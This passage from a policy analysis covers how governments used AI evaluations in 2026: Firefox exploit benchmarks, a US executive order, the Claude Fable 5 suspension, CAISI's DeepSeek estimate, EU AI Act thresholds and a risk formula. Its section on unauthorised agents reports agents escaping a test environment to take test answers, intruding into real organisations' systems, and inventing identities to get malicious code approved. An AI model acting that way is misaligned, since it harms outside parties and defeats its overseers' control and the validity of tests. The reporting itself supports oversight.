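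However, Anthropic stated in the model's system card that almost every full success used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already patched. Anthropic told the model to start each trial from a particular category of crash but let it look at the others, and it nearly always ended up at those two bugs. Anthropic then repeated the test without them. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's charts, gives a full-success rate of only 4.4% for the repeated test.

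| Firefox test | Full success | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all bugs | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Mythos Preview, without the two easiest bugs | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, all bugs | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Opus 4.6, without the two easiest bugs | About 0% | 7.6% |

The critics are right that 72.4% is not the model's chance of exploiting a typical Firefox bug, because the 250 trials were closer to 250 attempts at one problem than to 250 different problems. But the 4.4% doesn't show that the model was nearly harmless without the two bugs. The model still gained at least partial control as often as before, and it remained well ahead of Opus 4.6.

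Officials could reasonably use either figure, depending on what they want to know. An attacker needs only one good bug, so 72.4% better indicates what the model could do with a large collection of unpatched bugs, while 4.4% better indicates how much a defender gains by patching the easiest ones first. Neither figure predicts success against a real browser, because Anthropic had removed the barrier that normally contains an attack, along with other defences.

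Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of model usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

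Epoch AI's estimate includes results from both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier evidence. Still, it supports a more moderate conclusion than either the launch claims or the accusations of hype. Officials could not have read it before June.

### The American response

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold for labelling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and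 agencies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) contrasts the order's 30 days of access with the 90 in an earlier draft. It describes this as access before publication, but under the final text the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order doesn't require companies to disclose anything.

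The order's stated reason is that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". It names no model and cites no test, so the connection with Mythos comes from journalists. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up policy work it had already begun. White House officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to soften its "full-speed-ahead" approach.

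The timing and the clearinghouse make this account plausible, but the account doesn't establish which evidence persuaded officials. They may have relied on Anthropic's claims, the British test or their own tests. They also treated the model as a defensive tool as well as a threat. According to Insurance Journal, they had pressed for more federal agencies to get access to Mythos so that the agencies could look for weaknesses in their own networks.

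Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

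The order had stated that its section on new models did not authorise compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 under its existing powers over exports. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the restriction ended on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to the model the next day as part of an agreement, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

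A single way around a safeguard can justify quick action even if the model's average scores are reassuring, because many people can copy the method once they know it. But without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether this one justified an 18-day suspension or know what had changed by the end of it.

### CAISI's estimate of a Chinese model

Governments also use evaluations to correct public estimates of AI capability without restricting anything. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind.

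CAISI estimated models' ability with a simple form of item response theory and compared the result with the release dates of American models. On its scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds of success.

That difference comes almost entirely from three of the nine tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
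|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| Average of the other six | 88% | 87% |

CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, and these three tests carry half the total weight. A reader who cares mostly about mathematics and science would find no lag behind Opus 4.6. However, both models score above 90% on several of the other six tests, so those tests leave little room to show a difference.

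PortBench is not public, and only a few outside parties have had access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. DeepSeek's weaker scores on them are what one would expect if its training had made it better at public tests than at similar new tasks. Harder tests would also produce weaker scores, so the comparison doesn't prove contamination.

CAISI, an American agency, has an obvious interest in finding that a Chinese model is behind. To guard against bias, it chose its tests before it saw the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI deliberately selected evidence for that finding, but they don't remove the effect of choices it made in advance, such as the limit on tokens or the equal weighting of fields.

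The lag between open models and the leading ones suggests how long a restricted release such as Mythos Preview's can protect defenders before anyone can download a comparable model. Officials who plan around this lag should use an estimate specific to the danger. The AI Security Institute found that one open model trailed the leaders by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. An official who relied on CAISI's general figure of eight months could therefore overestimate how long defenders have.

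CAISI's work can also influence what the government buys. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation during federal procurement. A developer whose model scores low in such an evaluation could lose a contract without any ban from CAISI.

### Benchmarks in European law

In the European Union, an evaluation can help change a company's legal duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act provides for using benchmarks to judge this, but it sets no passing score.

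The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its autonomy, access to tools, size, training data and number of users. Developers of designated models must test them further, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

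Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, and the figure doesn't depend on elicitation or on whether test questions leaked. But it measures the effort put into a model rather than what the model can do, so a more efficient developer may reach the same ability while staying below the threshold. The benchmark criterion lets the Commission deal with such cases. Because the Act sets no cutoff score, developers can't train a model to score just below one, but they also can't know in advance how the Commission will weigh a result.

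The American order relies more on tests but attaches weaker consequences to them. Whether a model counts as "covered" depends on a secret benchmark, but developers take part voluntarily. Keeping the benchmark secret makes contamination less likely and hides hacking methods from criminals. It also prevents outside researchers from finding faulty questions like those OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified.

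### From measured uplift to risk

A classification doesn't tell an official how much harm to expect. Luca Righetti, who studies AI and biological risk, has proposed a method for converting the uplift measured in a trial into an estimate of risk. The simplest calculation of this kind is

$$\Delta R = N\,u\,q$$

where N is the number of people a year who would seriously attempt an attack, u is the increase in the share who complete the laboratory work because they have AI, and q is the chance that someone who completes it goes on to cause an epidemic. For small values, ΔR is the added probability of an epidemic each year.

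Active Site's trial of novices doesn't by itself rule out a serious increase in risk. Its estimated uplift of −1.4 percentage points implies no added risk, but so few participants succeeded that the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 points. If two such novices a year made an attempt and q were 5% (both figures are invented for illustration), an uplift of six points would add 2 × 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.6 percentage points, to the yearly risk. That is twice the 0.3% risk that the median forecaster had given for all large human-caused outbreaks in 2028.

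The guesses for N and q matter at least as much as the trial. If both guesses were ten times too high, the added risk would be 0.006% instead of 0.6%. An official might therefore learn more from intelligence about who is likely to try than from a second trial. The formula also treats N as fixed, although people may be more willing to try if they believe AI will help them. It also assumes that real attackers resemble the trial's volunteers.

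Writing out the calculation still helps, because it shows where two officials disagree. If they accept the same trial but differ over N, more laboratory testing won't settle the disagreement.

### Agents that acted without permission

From July 2026, officials also had to respond to evidence that no one had planned to collect. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August, The Indian Express reported that the AI Security Institute had seen similar behaviour when one of its agents invented online identities in a failed attempt to persuade a person to approve malicious code.

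Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting. Its tests were meant to measure how well models could hack a target when told to, but they revealed something about what models would do to people who were not the target, which a score for hacking ability can't show.

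Anthropic's three cases amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but the chance that a model will misbehave when it can may be much higher. Anthropic attributed the cases to test environments that mistakenly gave the models internet access. If only a few hundred runs had that access, the rate among them would be around one in a hundred. Officials who want to use these incidents as evidence need to know how many runs had internet access.

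Narayan said in August that the incidents showed the importance of safety testing. They also showed that a test can endanger people outside it, which is a reason for stricter controls on evaluators, including his own institute. By October his proposals went beyond testing. He said in a speech that the government would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents and amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he also cited an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without permission.

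Unlike with the American order, an official publicly named the events that prompted his proposals. Many details were still undecided, including which organisations would have to report. Reports of near misses could be used to calculate the rates missing from the first disclosures, provided that companies also record how often their agents had the opportunity to cause harm.

The incidents affected developers' judgements too. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

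### Whether outside evaluators get access

Officials can trust a result more if someone other than the developer produced it. But the UK AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and it can't approve or ban them. It had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but in September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

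On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as the end of an American block, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

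A missing test is difficult to interpret because outsiders often can't tell why the model was withheld from testing. If a government withheld it for diplomatic reasons, the gap is almost no evidence of what the model can do. If a developer withheld it because it expected a bad result, the published results will look too reassuring. Officials should at least avoid treating the absence of a warning as evidence of safety.

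Shared methods don't solve this problem. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the governments' network of AI safety institutes took its current name in December 2025 and focused on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. Shared methods would make it easier for members to repeat one another's tests, but only if more than one member has access to the model.

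Evaluators can also work inside an AI company, as METR did during its 11-week investigation at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator can examine unreleased models and internal records, and may notice weak elicitation or a misconfigured test that an outsider with a few weeks' access would miss. This access should make officials more confident that the evaluation worked as described, but it helps other readers less when the company redacts important evidence, as Anthropic did.

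An evaluator embedded in a company also depends on the company's continued permission. Developers and evaluators could reduce this dependence by agreeing, before there are any results, on what the evaluator may publish and who decides on redactions. A government body could receive the full report and rerun a sample of the tests. Such an agreement would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, where the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a weakness was and the public had no independent account of it.
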